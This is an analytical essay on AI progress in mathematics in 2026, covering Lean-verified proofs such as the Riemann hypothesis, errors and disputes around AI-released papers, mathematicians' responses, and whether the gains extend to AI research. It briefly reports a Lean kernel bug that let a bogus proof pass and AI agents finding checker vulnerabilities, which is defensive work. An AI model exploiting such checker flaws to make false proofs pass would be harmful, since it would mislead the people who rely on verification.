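Formalization kept getting faster. Anthropic researchers reported on November 9 that the job that had taken 11 days now took 30 hours. In early November the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages that nobody had fully understood. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers in the process.

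For a theorem like that, the statement is harder to trust than the proof. Buzzard explains on Xena that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of some very complicated groups, and that he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. A mistake in one of them would probably have made the theorem false, and Lean would then have rejected every attempt to prove it.

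### Certifying the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis has a much shorter statement, only two lines of code in Mathlib. It covers every zero of the zeta function except the long-known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formal statement came from a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument.

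No referee could have checked a prose version of the proof. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge tried one written by the AI, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, and called it an "unreadable travesty". Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

The 17-million-line Lean version took a day to certify. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same proof file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities, and several independently written checkers accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a checker called nanoda needed 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, needed just over three minutes on 64.

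The independent checkers mattered because Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown in September that a bug in every stable version up to that one let Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

AI has been useful both for finding such flaws and for guarding against them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's checker. Claude wrote con-leche under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that its algorithm is consistent if set theory is. Bugs in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause trouble, so the developers also produced a version in the programming language Rust.

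On November 25 a 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof appeared, less than half a percent of the length of the original. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed this version too.

### Errors in the October release

In OpenAI's release of October 6, a model produced proofs faster than anyone formalized them. Estimates of the share with formal proofs differ depending on what is counted. Xena says that about 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs at about a third.

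OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours of releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three papers had Lean code. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

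The 17 known cases are about 2.4% of the papers. That is a minimum, since few people could have read much of the release in four days. The withdrawals are only weak evidence that papers with Lean code were more reliable. If 55% of the papers had no Lean code, three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six. Lean would certainly have caught a sign error in a proof it checked, but we can't tell from these numbers alone how many such errors it prevented.

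Lean code can also fail to cover a paper's main claim, as it did for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive result in itself. Even when the code seems to match the claim, someone has to confirm that it does. Nobody had checked the whole release by October 10, and many papers were still unchecked in mid-November, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

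For the theorem about zeros of the zeta function, this confirmation is easy because the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. An outsider has repeated the check. The release's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is harder to assess. The claimed result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues report that the 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed at the time. An error in either could invalidate the proof.

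### Better feedback or better models

He considers autoformalization one of the main reasons everything else in mathematics happened so fast in 2026. Anthropic says writing Lean seems to help Claude find new results as well as check old ones, because Claude can test a hypothesis with a partial formal proof, much as it would with a numerical simulation. This is plausible, but Anthropic presents it as an impression and gives no comparison between runs with and without Lean.

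He's explanation for the interval doesn't fit the dates very well. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, the same month that Meta tried and failed to formalize textbooks. Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem three months later. Reliable autoformalization of long proofs may therefore have sped up the results of late summer and autumn, but it probably didn't end the interval. A company could have had a better private system by May. Even so, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent reported, and more than half of them appeared without a complete Lean proof.

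Differences between models are also evidence against feedback as the main cause. In the same loop with Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78 of Moalla and colleagues' 100 research questions and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 50. AlphaProof, a small, specialised model, is an even clearer case. It got very good feedback from Lean on every step, but working alone it solved none of the nine open Erdős problems that Gemini solved with Lean.

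Some evidence also suggests that changing the feedback can help when the model stays the same. The claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve five of the 2025 olympiad problems relied on the model criticising and revising its own drafts. Switching to Prove2Me rescued the Fermat project, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the failed attempts used the same model. Besides providing feedback, Prove2Me also helped the agents divide the work and remember what they had finished.

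Better feedback and better models are hard to separate because the grader of an ordinary proof is usually a model too. A stronger model can detect subtler errors when grading, and training with a better grader can produce a stronger model. This cycle could have run throughout the interval without any single breakthrough. It would explain why models became more reliable over long arguments, and why a grader good enough for the olympiad in July 2025 might have needed many more months of improvement before it was useful on research problems.

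To test this, a company could train the same model twice, once with its 2025 grader and once with its 2026 grader, and compare the results on open problems. No company has published such a comparison. OpenAI describes the model behind its October results only as an internal frontier model, and released the prompts for just ten of the proofs, with condensed summaries of the attempts. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the model's training used Lean, what graded its ordinary proofs, or whether it differed from the gold-level model of 2025 mainly in size or in how it was trained.

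## Delays between what AI can do and what mathematics gains

When OpenAI's model reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Mathematicians outside OpenAI couldn't try the model on open problems, so part of the interval may simply have been a wait for access. There are other waits between a capable model and a benefit to mathematics:

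1. A company has a capable model, but nobody outside can use it.
2. The model is public, but mathematicians haven't tried it on their research.
3. They are using it, but they have no result yet.
4. They have a proof, but not a paper that others can read.
5. They have a paper, but other mathematicians haven't accepted or understood it.

Only the first three can postpone a result, so the last two can't explain why important results took until May 2026. They may still explain why a field gains less from a proof than the announcement suggests.

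### From private models to public ones

By 2026 the wait for access to a new model could be short. OpenAI announced ten results from an unreleased version of Astra on August 1, and by early September Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was using Astra to check and write up his own work. The company developing a model has hardly any wait. OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes result on August 28 and started using it on the problem on September 1.

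Even well-connected mathematicians get access to new models only slightly before everyone else. Gowers (2026) says in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that he has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group and has had early access to some models, but typically only a few days before their release.

Using an older model instead of the newest one could still make a large difference. OpenAI's October release settled a major question about an infinite group called Thompson's group F. Xiaolei Wu had tried many times to answer that question with ChatGPT. In the reactions that Proofs and Prompts collected, Wu guesses that he failed because he didn't have the newest model or enough tokens. Tokens cost money, so a public release doesn't fix a shortage of them.

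Public models were already useful when the interval ended. The four systems in First Proof's June test used models that were public on May 28, and together they solved seven of the ten problems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, which many mathematicians could have afforded.

### How many mathematicians used AI

The evidence on adoption is poor. In March 2026 Zimmer and colleagues wrote that research without any AI "remains the predominant mode". This was their judgement rather than a survey result. However, they were promoting a system for AI-assisted research, so they had no obvious reason to understate how much researchers use AI.

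Individual accounts suggest that mathematicians became more interested in AI once the models had done something impressive. Lazić writes in *Where I stand on AI* that he mostly ignored AI before May 2026 because it dealt with problems he considered irrelevant to the progress of mathematics. According to Jiang and colleagues, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription, but in August 2026 he reported that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. If these cases are typical, mathematicians were slow to adopt AI partly because its results were weak, so slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for those results.

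Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) reports figures published by the Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes the influence of AI companies. On October 21, the group had 1,008 members, of whom 654 had promised not to use AI in their research. People join because they are worried about AI, so the figures can't be applied to mathematicians in general. But even in this group, about a third had not made the optional promise.

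Counting papers that disclose AI use would give only a minimum, because it would miss authors who used AI without disclosing it. None of this evidence shows what share of mathematicians used AI in any month of the interval, so an estimate of how many months of delay slow adoption caused would be a guess.

Some mathematicians avoided the wait for access by joining the companies. A few hours after receiving the Fields Medal in late July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was joining OpenAI, Coda Story reports. Weinreich (2026) adds in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* that Tsimerman was taking academic leave to work on AI safety. He had already stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career. Moves like his may speed up research inside the companies, but they leave universities with fewer mathematicians to teach and to referee papers.

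### Buckmaster and Alpöge

The dates of Buckmaster's work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic are unusually well documented, so they show how long the later waits can be. Working privately, not on behalf of their employers, the two used language models to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method for building singularities.

According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, progress was slow for most of a year. Then, on August 15, 2026, the researchers had a proof that the frictionless Euler equations can develop a singularity under a smooth external force. Buckmaster says the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him was the most horrendous he had ever read.

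Lean verified the proof on August 22. They could have published at once, but Buckmaster wanted people to read an ordinary mathematical argument first, not just a formal certificate. The pair spent the next two weeks working around the clock to understand and rewrite the proof. On September 6 they learned that OpenAI had a proof for the full Navier–Stokes equations. They posted their results just before midnight on September 7, with an apology for the quality of the writing, and OpenAI announced its proof the next day.

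| | Buckmaster and Alpöge (Euler) | OpenAI (Navier–Stokes) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of work to proof | About a year | About 88 hours |
| Proof to Lean verification | 7 days | 17 hours |
| Lean verification to publication | 16 days | 2 days |

In both cases, a large part of the work came after the proof, though their speeds can't be compared fairly because OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and the problems were different. If OpenAI's agents had found their proof instantly, the company would still have needed about three of the seven days between launch and announcement. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent more than twice as long on the writing as on the Lean verification, and Buckmaster would have preferred to spend several more weeks writing.

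This delay arose because people were still doing some of the thinking, including understanding and rewriting a proof, at human speed. It isn't evidence that mathematics depends on anything besides thinking.

### The dispute over credit

Both sides agree that a rumour prompted OpenAI's effort. They disagree about how much OpenAI's result owed to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

Buckmaster says that OpenAI first prompted its model after information about his work had reached the company. He found OpenAI's choice of problem suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else pursuing the prize using a smooth external force. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex, and he says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. He stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone of it. He also alleges that OpenAI's Sébastien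 Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says it set its agents to work on every version of the problem, with and without an external force, and that neither its researchers nor the agents saw the pair's work before publication. OpenAI thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. It recognises that the two were first to solve the Euler problem with an external force. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the approaches "appear to be different". But Bubeck has described the two methods that use an external force as similar.

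The public evidence doesn't settle whether the pair's data played any part. But the undisputed facts are enough to change how mathematicians behave. In a comment that Willison reprints, Terence Tao warns that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort on a problem before the people working on it have finished. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. If they do, AI will have created a new delay, because others can't build on work they don't know about.

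### From a correct proof to a readable one

Checking proofs used to be one of the slowest steps, but Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI published its Lean proof at the same time as its ordinary one.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't make it easy to follow. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao makes the same complaint as First Proof's referees, that AI-written proofs give too much space to routine steps and too little to the most original ones. They also tend to leave out the overview that would help a reader decide whether the argument is worth the effort.

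Tao expects AI to get better at this, but he thinks a proof can also be too polished. When people write proofs, they often leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. An AI that made every step look equally easy would remove that guidance. As a young man, Tao covered a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but he learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers.

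The two-week wait in the Buckmaster–Alpöge case could therefore shrink quickly. Better models could write clearer first drafts, and people can ask a model to explain a difficult step. This has already helped with some results, such as Engel's geometric reconstruction of the six-sphere proof.

### The queue for readers

Tao describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and absorb it, and working it into the standard theory that textbooks teach. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. AI has accelerated the first two stages far more than the others.

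The delay can grow over time. Suppose the mathematicians in a field can read 100 papers a month and write 100 papers a month. If AI doubles the number they write but doesn't help them read, the queue grows by 100 papers every month. After a year it contains 1,200 papers, and a new paper waits a year to be read. After two years the wait is two years. The queue stops growing only if people read faster or become more selective.

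There are signs of a queue of unchecked AI proofs. Scientific American reports that journal editors already receive more of them than they can vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, says AI can be extremely useful but that this benefit is getting small compared with "the huge mess around it". Tao notes that the site for Erdős problems has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to vouch for. Some of the people who submitted them admit they aren't qualified to vouch for them.

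After the October release, Henry Wilton found more than a dozen solutions to problems he cared about and estimated that checking and digesting all of them would take months. The proofs became public too recently for anyone to know how long it will take to turn them into standard theory.

Short results can move through the queue much faster. For the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Weinreich counts tens of follow-up papers within a week, many written with AI. By contrast, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reported that mathematicians were still trying to make sense of the Riemann proof two weeks after it was announced. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize, because it had written the rules before anyone expected an AI to help solve the problem.

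### Declarations and guidelines

Mathematicians' organisations have mostly tried to protect these later stages. The first major statement was the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in September 2025. A working group of 16 people wrote it over eight months and published it on June 2.

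The declaration asks authors to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for correctness, credit earlier work and provide formal proofs where feasible. It also asks them to consider whether preserving the values of mathematics "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". More than 2,600 people signed it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. In *mathematics is not rational really*, siliconreckoner writes that the declaration represented something of a consensus by the time of the union's congress in July.

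The next statement came much more quickly, after about a week of discussion. On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published it as a declaration. Tao, one of the 25, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) and regretted the lack of time to consult more widely. The medallists accuse AI companies of treating famous problems as benchmarks and announcing solutions before anyone has written them up properly or credited earlier work. By late September about 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration. On September 21, nine mathematicians set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence to advise the companies.

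The Association for Human Mathematics, which more than 100 mathematicians launched on September 9 after Weinreich had called for total opposition to AI in mathematics, goes further. According to the association's *Members*, everyone who joins promises not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated mathematical texts. Members can also choose to promise to do research without AI. The group is also drafting policies on teaching, hiring and journals, as Proofs and Prompts' *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) explains.

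Weinreich distrusts even the neutral tests of AI. He objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded First Proof and that some of the money went into research grants for the referees. His concern about independence is fair, but the referees didn't know which system had written each solution, so they couldn't easily have favoured a particular company.

Other mathematicians reject withdrawing from AI. Roman Sauer, whose trick appeared in two of OpenAI's October proofs, argues that retreating to whatever still seems distinctively human would leave mathematicians with a shrinking role. Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but worries that the community could become bitterly divided.

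These campaigns cannot have caused the interval, because the first declaration appeared after it ended. They could lengthen some delays in future, because a mathematician who avoids AI may take longer to reach a result. Rules on disclosure and attribution add work for authors but save readers time.

### What slow adoption explains

OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture with a model it had not yet released. The ten results in August, the Navier–Stokes proof and the October papers also came from models that had not yet been released. Delays in public release and slow adoption by outside mathematicians therefore explain little about when these results arrived.

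OpenAI's researchers were already testing models on open problems in 2025 and got minor results, which suggests that the models were weaker then. But OpenAI hasn't said how many problems it tried before May 2026 or how much computing it used, so a lack of effort inside the companies could still account for some of the ten months.

Outside the companies, access probably mattered more. In October, solutions that had seemed about a year away surprised Wu. By November, computer scientists were getting major results from models that anyone could pay for. Mathematicians might have achieved more in late 2025 with access to the gold-level models, but the modest results inside the companies suggest the difference would not have been dramatic.

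The later delays explain more about what mathematics has gained so far. A company can produce hundreds of papers in less time than a specialist needs to understand one, so a count of proofs overstates how much new mathematics people can use.

### Whether understanding is a delay

This conclusion holds only if people need to understand a proof before they can use it, and sometimes they need only to know that the result is true. Many theorems in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis. Once Lean had verified a proof of the hypothesis, those theorems no longer depended on an unproved assumption, even though hardly anyone understood the proof.

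The Fields medallists' declaration argues that understanding is the main purpose of mathematics and that solving problems is only a means to it. Mathematicians often say the same in grant proposals. One reports in Boston Review that "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten recent proposals from his department. But the profession doesn't reward understanding to the same degree. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, complains that it gives credit for being the first to prove a theorem, although much of the hard work is making sense of existing results.

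Tao explains that this mismatch mattered less before AI because people usually had to develop new ideas to solve a hard problem, and they trained students and wrote textbooks along the way. The number of solved problems was therefore a reasonable measure of overall progress. He cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. An AI company can now increase the number of solved problems without doing the other work that used to accompany a solution.

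Gowers illustrates what people can learn from a problem they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove part of Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes, then at the differences between those differences:

```
1    8    27    64    125
  7    19    37    61
    12    18    24
       6     6
```

The last row is constant, and 6 is 3 × 2 × 1. Gowers found that fourth powers eventually give 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and so on for higher powers. He didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but when his teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. He would not have learned this from a finished proof.

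Gowers still refused to sign the declaration, because he doesn't think understanding has to come first for everyone. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others have the opposite priorities. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that standards of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though no individual can fully absorb it. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs similarly. His employer builds systems that produce such proofs, but his historical point is sound.

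Weinreich is not convinced that people will learn much from proofs that AI both writes and explains. He compares such people to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but is only relaying moves. The comparison is fair for someone who posts an AI's proof without reading it. It fits less well when an AI's explanation helps a mathematician understand something well enough to do new work, as happened with the six-sphere.

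How much the pace of human understanding limits future progress depends largely on who does the research. AI systems can already build on proofs that few people have read, so the number of theorems could keep growing while human understanding falls behind. But people still choose most of the questions, and to choose well they need to know why earlier results are true. As long as that remains the case, time spent understanding a result is part of producing the next one, even if it delays the result's use.

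## Whether the record in mathematics carries over to other work

The fourth premise of the argument from mathematics is that its results carry over to other work limited by thinking, including parts of AI research. This could be false even if AI greatly accelerated mathematics in 2026, because mathematics may have advantages that other fields lack. How far the gains spread depends partly on where they came from. Gains from training on work that a computer can check should spread mainly to other checkable work, while gains from models that think better in general should spread much further.

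### Work that a computer can test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is 90% enriched, but the company's process might be able to enrich uranium further.

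Reinforcement learning needs a score, and it doesn't much matter what the score measures. Researchers can score a proof by checking it in Lean, a program meant to run fast by timing it, and a new training method by measuring the accuracy of the resulting model.

But some definite tests take far less time or computing power than others. One checker accepted the 17-million-line Riemann proof in just over three minutes. Testing a training method properly can take a long run on many chips, since a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. A clinical trial is a definite test of a drug, but it takes years. A model could learn from millions of proof checks in the time it takes to complete one drug trial.

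The Riemann proof is also imperfect evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, because Alpöge recognised the old method behind it and guided Claude to the right setting.

### Better prediction as a general gain

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a reason to expect gains beyond mathematics. He argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

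He measures the result by log-perplexity, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each small piece of a text before seeing it, averaged over the whole text. A lower number means better predictions. The figures in the second column below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column follows from them if the logarithms are natural.

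| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a model at 0.76 would reach the range in the last row in five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

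Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training and longer reasoning, which were apparently enough for olympiad gold. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the important research results followed. If better pretraining produced those results, mathematics gained from a general improvement, and work without automatic tests should benefit too.

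The evidence for this is mostly timing. Companies probably improved the later stages of training in the same months, and nobody has published a comparison that separates the two. OpenAI's measurements also used a small sample of its own code and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

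Pachocki also suggests in his post that a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This would be the most important way for the fourth premise to be true, because better pretraining would improve AI in every field.

### How well AI does AI research

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Models are also getting better at tasks that are hard to score, but they remain weaker on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test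 resembles posing a good question, and AI has rarely posed good questions in mathematics either.

OpenAI's agents are similarly uneven on the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (Huxiu, 2026) gives the figure for March as 23%. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. A good test is evidently not enough to make a task easy for AI, since inference code is fairly easy to test. A program can compare its output and speed with the expected values.

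The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR investigated the company with unusually deep access, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Since October 2025, the capabilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

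Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress relative to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company said in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it.

Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The lower end of the range, 1.3, would be a much smaller change than a doubling. Even a doubling looks modest next to mathematics, where important AI results went from none to hundreds between April and October, although the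 two changes aren't measured on the same scale.

### Why experiments matter

Unlike in mathematics, most ideas in AI research need to be tested by experiment. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because researchers need compute to find out which algorithms are better.

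A simple formula shows what this does to acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows it from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If compute stays the same, ten times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times faster, and a hundred times as much makes it about 13 times faster. If compute grows as much as labour, progress speeds up by the full factor of 10 or 100.

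OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of where a company might be on this curve. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a researcher's, labour would have quadrupled, and the formula would give progress about 2.1 times as fast. That is probably too high, because agents tend to get the better-defined tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments, but the company doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

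Tadepalli uses the formula to question METR's view of what caused the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and the extra compute accounts for some of the progress. Tadepalli estimates that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic from 80% to less than half. The estimate is based on what a company in Anthropic's position should do, so data on what Anthropic actually did could change it considerably.

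The formula may be too optimistic because, unlike Amdahl's law, it has no upper limit, so enough extra thinking could produce any speedup. If researchers can't judge some ideas without a three-month training run, no amount of thinking will give an answer in a week. But thinking can also reduce the need for experiments, for example by finding a small test that reliably predicts the result of a large one. How often that happens is one of the main open questions between people who expect a software intelligence explosion and people who don't.

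Naam gives another reason to doubt that AI research will follow mathematics. The gap between benchmark trends and the length of the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI grew between June and October. Research at a company involves unclear goals and large, messy codebases, while an open problem in mathematics can usually be stated in a paragraph.

### From code to software that people use

Software development is an intermediate case. Writing code is thinking, and a computer can test much of it, but a finished product also has to suit its users. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work behind a release and AI makes it three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, developers could then finish releases only about 1.4 times as fast. Each release might also contain more than before, so counting releases could understate the gain.

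More software releases would not necessarily mean more use, because people have limited time for new software, just as mathematicians have limited time for new papers. A large increase in code output can therefore make little difference to users.

### Practical uses of the new theorems

Aaronson knew of no immediate practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He added this to his post on October 9, three days after the release, because people kept asking, but he thinks the question misunderstands how mathematics becomes useful. He has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all the papers, they would find new things to do with them, some of practical value. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, although he notes that people could also leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI.

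Individual results show why practical benefits may take a long time to arrive. The theorem that no zero of the zeta function has real part above 7/8 means that some algorithms, such as tests for whether a number is prime, no longer need random choices. Leech and colleagues judge that this has no practical value, because the randomized versions are already fast.

The result on the question that Aaronson posed in 2007 shows that a quantum computer can carry out any operation efficiently if it can consult the right "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly answers a certain kind of question. This could have implications for decoding the radiation that black holes should give off, but only if somebody finds an efficient way to build the oracle. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is useful mainly because programmers can learn from it which better approximations aren't worth looking for.

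A lack of applications after three days, or even two months, is weak evidence about the long run. It does show that faster progress in mathematics doesn't immediately speed up the fields that use it.

### Five kinds of work compared

The entries in this table are rough judgments.

| Kind of work | How much of the time is thinking | How easy the results are to check | Supply of stated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
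| Pure mathematics | Nearly all | Very easy once a proof is in Lean | Thousands, many of them decades old |
| Algorithms | Nearly all | Easy, with a proof or a timed run | Large |
| Software | Varies widely | Easy for faults, hard for usefulness | Many known bugs, fewer clear ideas for products |
| AI research | Much of it, but experiments set the pace of many projects | Automatic for some goals, but often expensive | A few clear targets, such as lower perplexity |
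| Laboratory science | Perhaps two-thirds | Slow, and experimental error blurs the results | Many broad goals, few exact questions |

The record in mathematics is most informative about work on algorithms, which has the same three advantages as mathematics. Theoretical computer science has kept pace with pure mathematics, and the new method for minimum spanning trees is one example. Progress on practical algorithms should be nearly as fast, because a program that sorts data or schedules deliveries takes little time to test. But the tests may not cover everything that happens in use, so some of the gains will disappear in practice.

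In software, the record suggests rapid gains on any task with a complete set of tests, such as translating a program into another language without changing what it does. It offers little evidence about deciding what to build. The number of useful products should therefore grow more slowly than the amount of code.

The record in mathematics suggests large gains for AI research in writing faster code and in finding improvements that show up in short experiments. Progress should be slower on questions that only a large training run can answer, and on choosing a research direction, which has no quick test. The evidence fits this forecast fairly well, but most of it comes from companies with an interest in how people see their progress.

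The record in mathematics is least likely to carry over to laboratory science. In the biomedical project that Hebenstreit and colleagues modelled, faster thinking alone still left a full year of laboratory work. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, concluded from the Riemann proof that superintelligence is coming, but he also said that AI's remaining gaps were in knowledge of particular fields, pipelines and experiments, according to Huxiu. Mostly mathematical parts of science, such as theoretical physics, should gain more than science as a whole.

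### A burst or a lasting rise

Hundreds of results in a few months could mean that mathematics is now progressing faster, or only that AI worked through a backlog. Suppose a field has 4,000 stated problems, a new model can solve 9% of them, and mathematicians pose 1,000 similar problems a year. The model solves 360 problems in its first month. After that, it can solve only 9% of the new problems, which is 90 a year, or 7.5 a month. The first month's pace therefore overstates the lasting rate by a factor of 48.

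Part of the 2026 record, the October release, drew on problems that people had already stated. Leech and colleagues count apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. Six releases of that size would exhaust such a list.

The proofs of the VP versus VNP conjecture suggest that similar models may also solve the same problems at about the same time. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on November 23 and OpenAI released another later that day. The theorems differ, since Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n by n grid needs at least roughly exp((log n)^(4/3)) arithmetic steps and OpenAI's shows that it needs at least roughly exp((log n)^(5/4)). But both proofs settle the same famous question, so together the two companies resolved only one.

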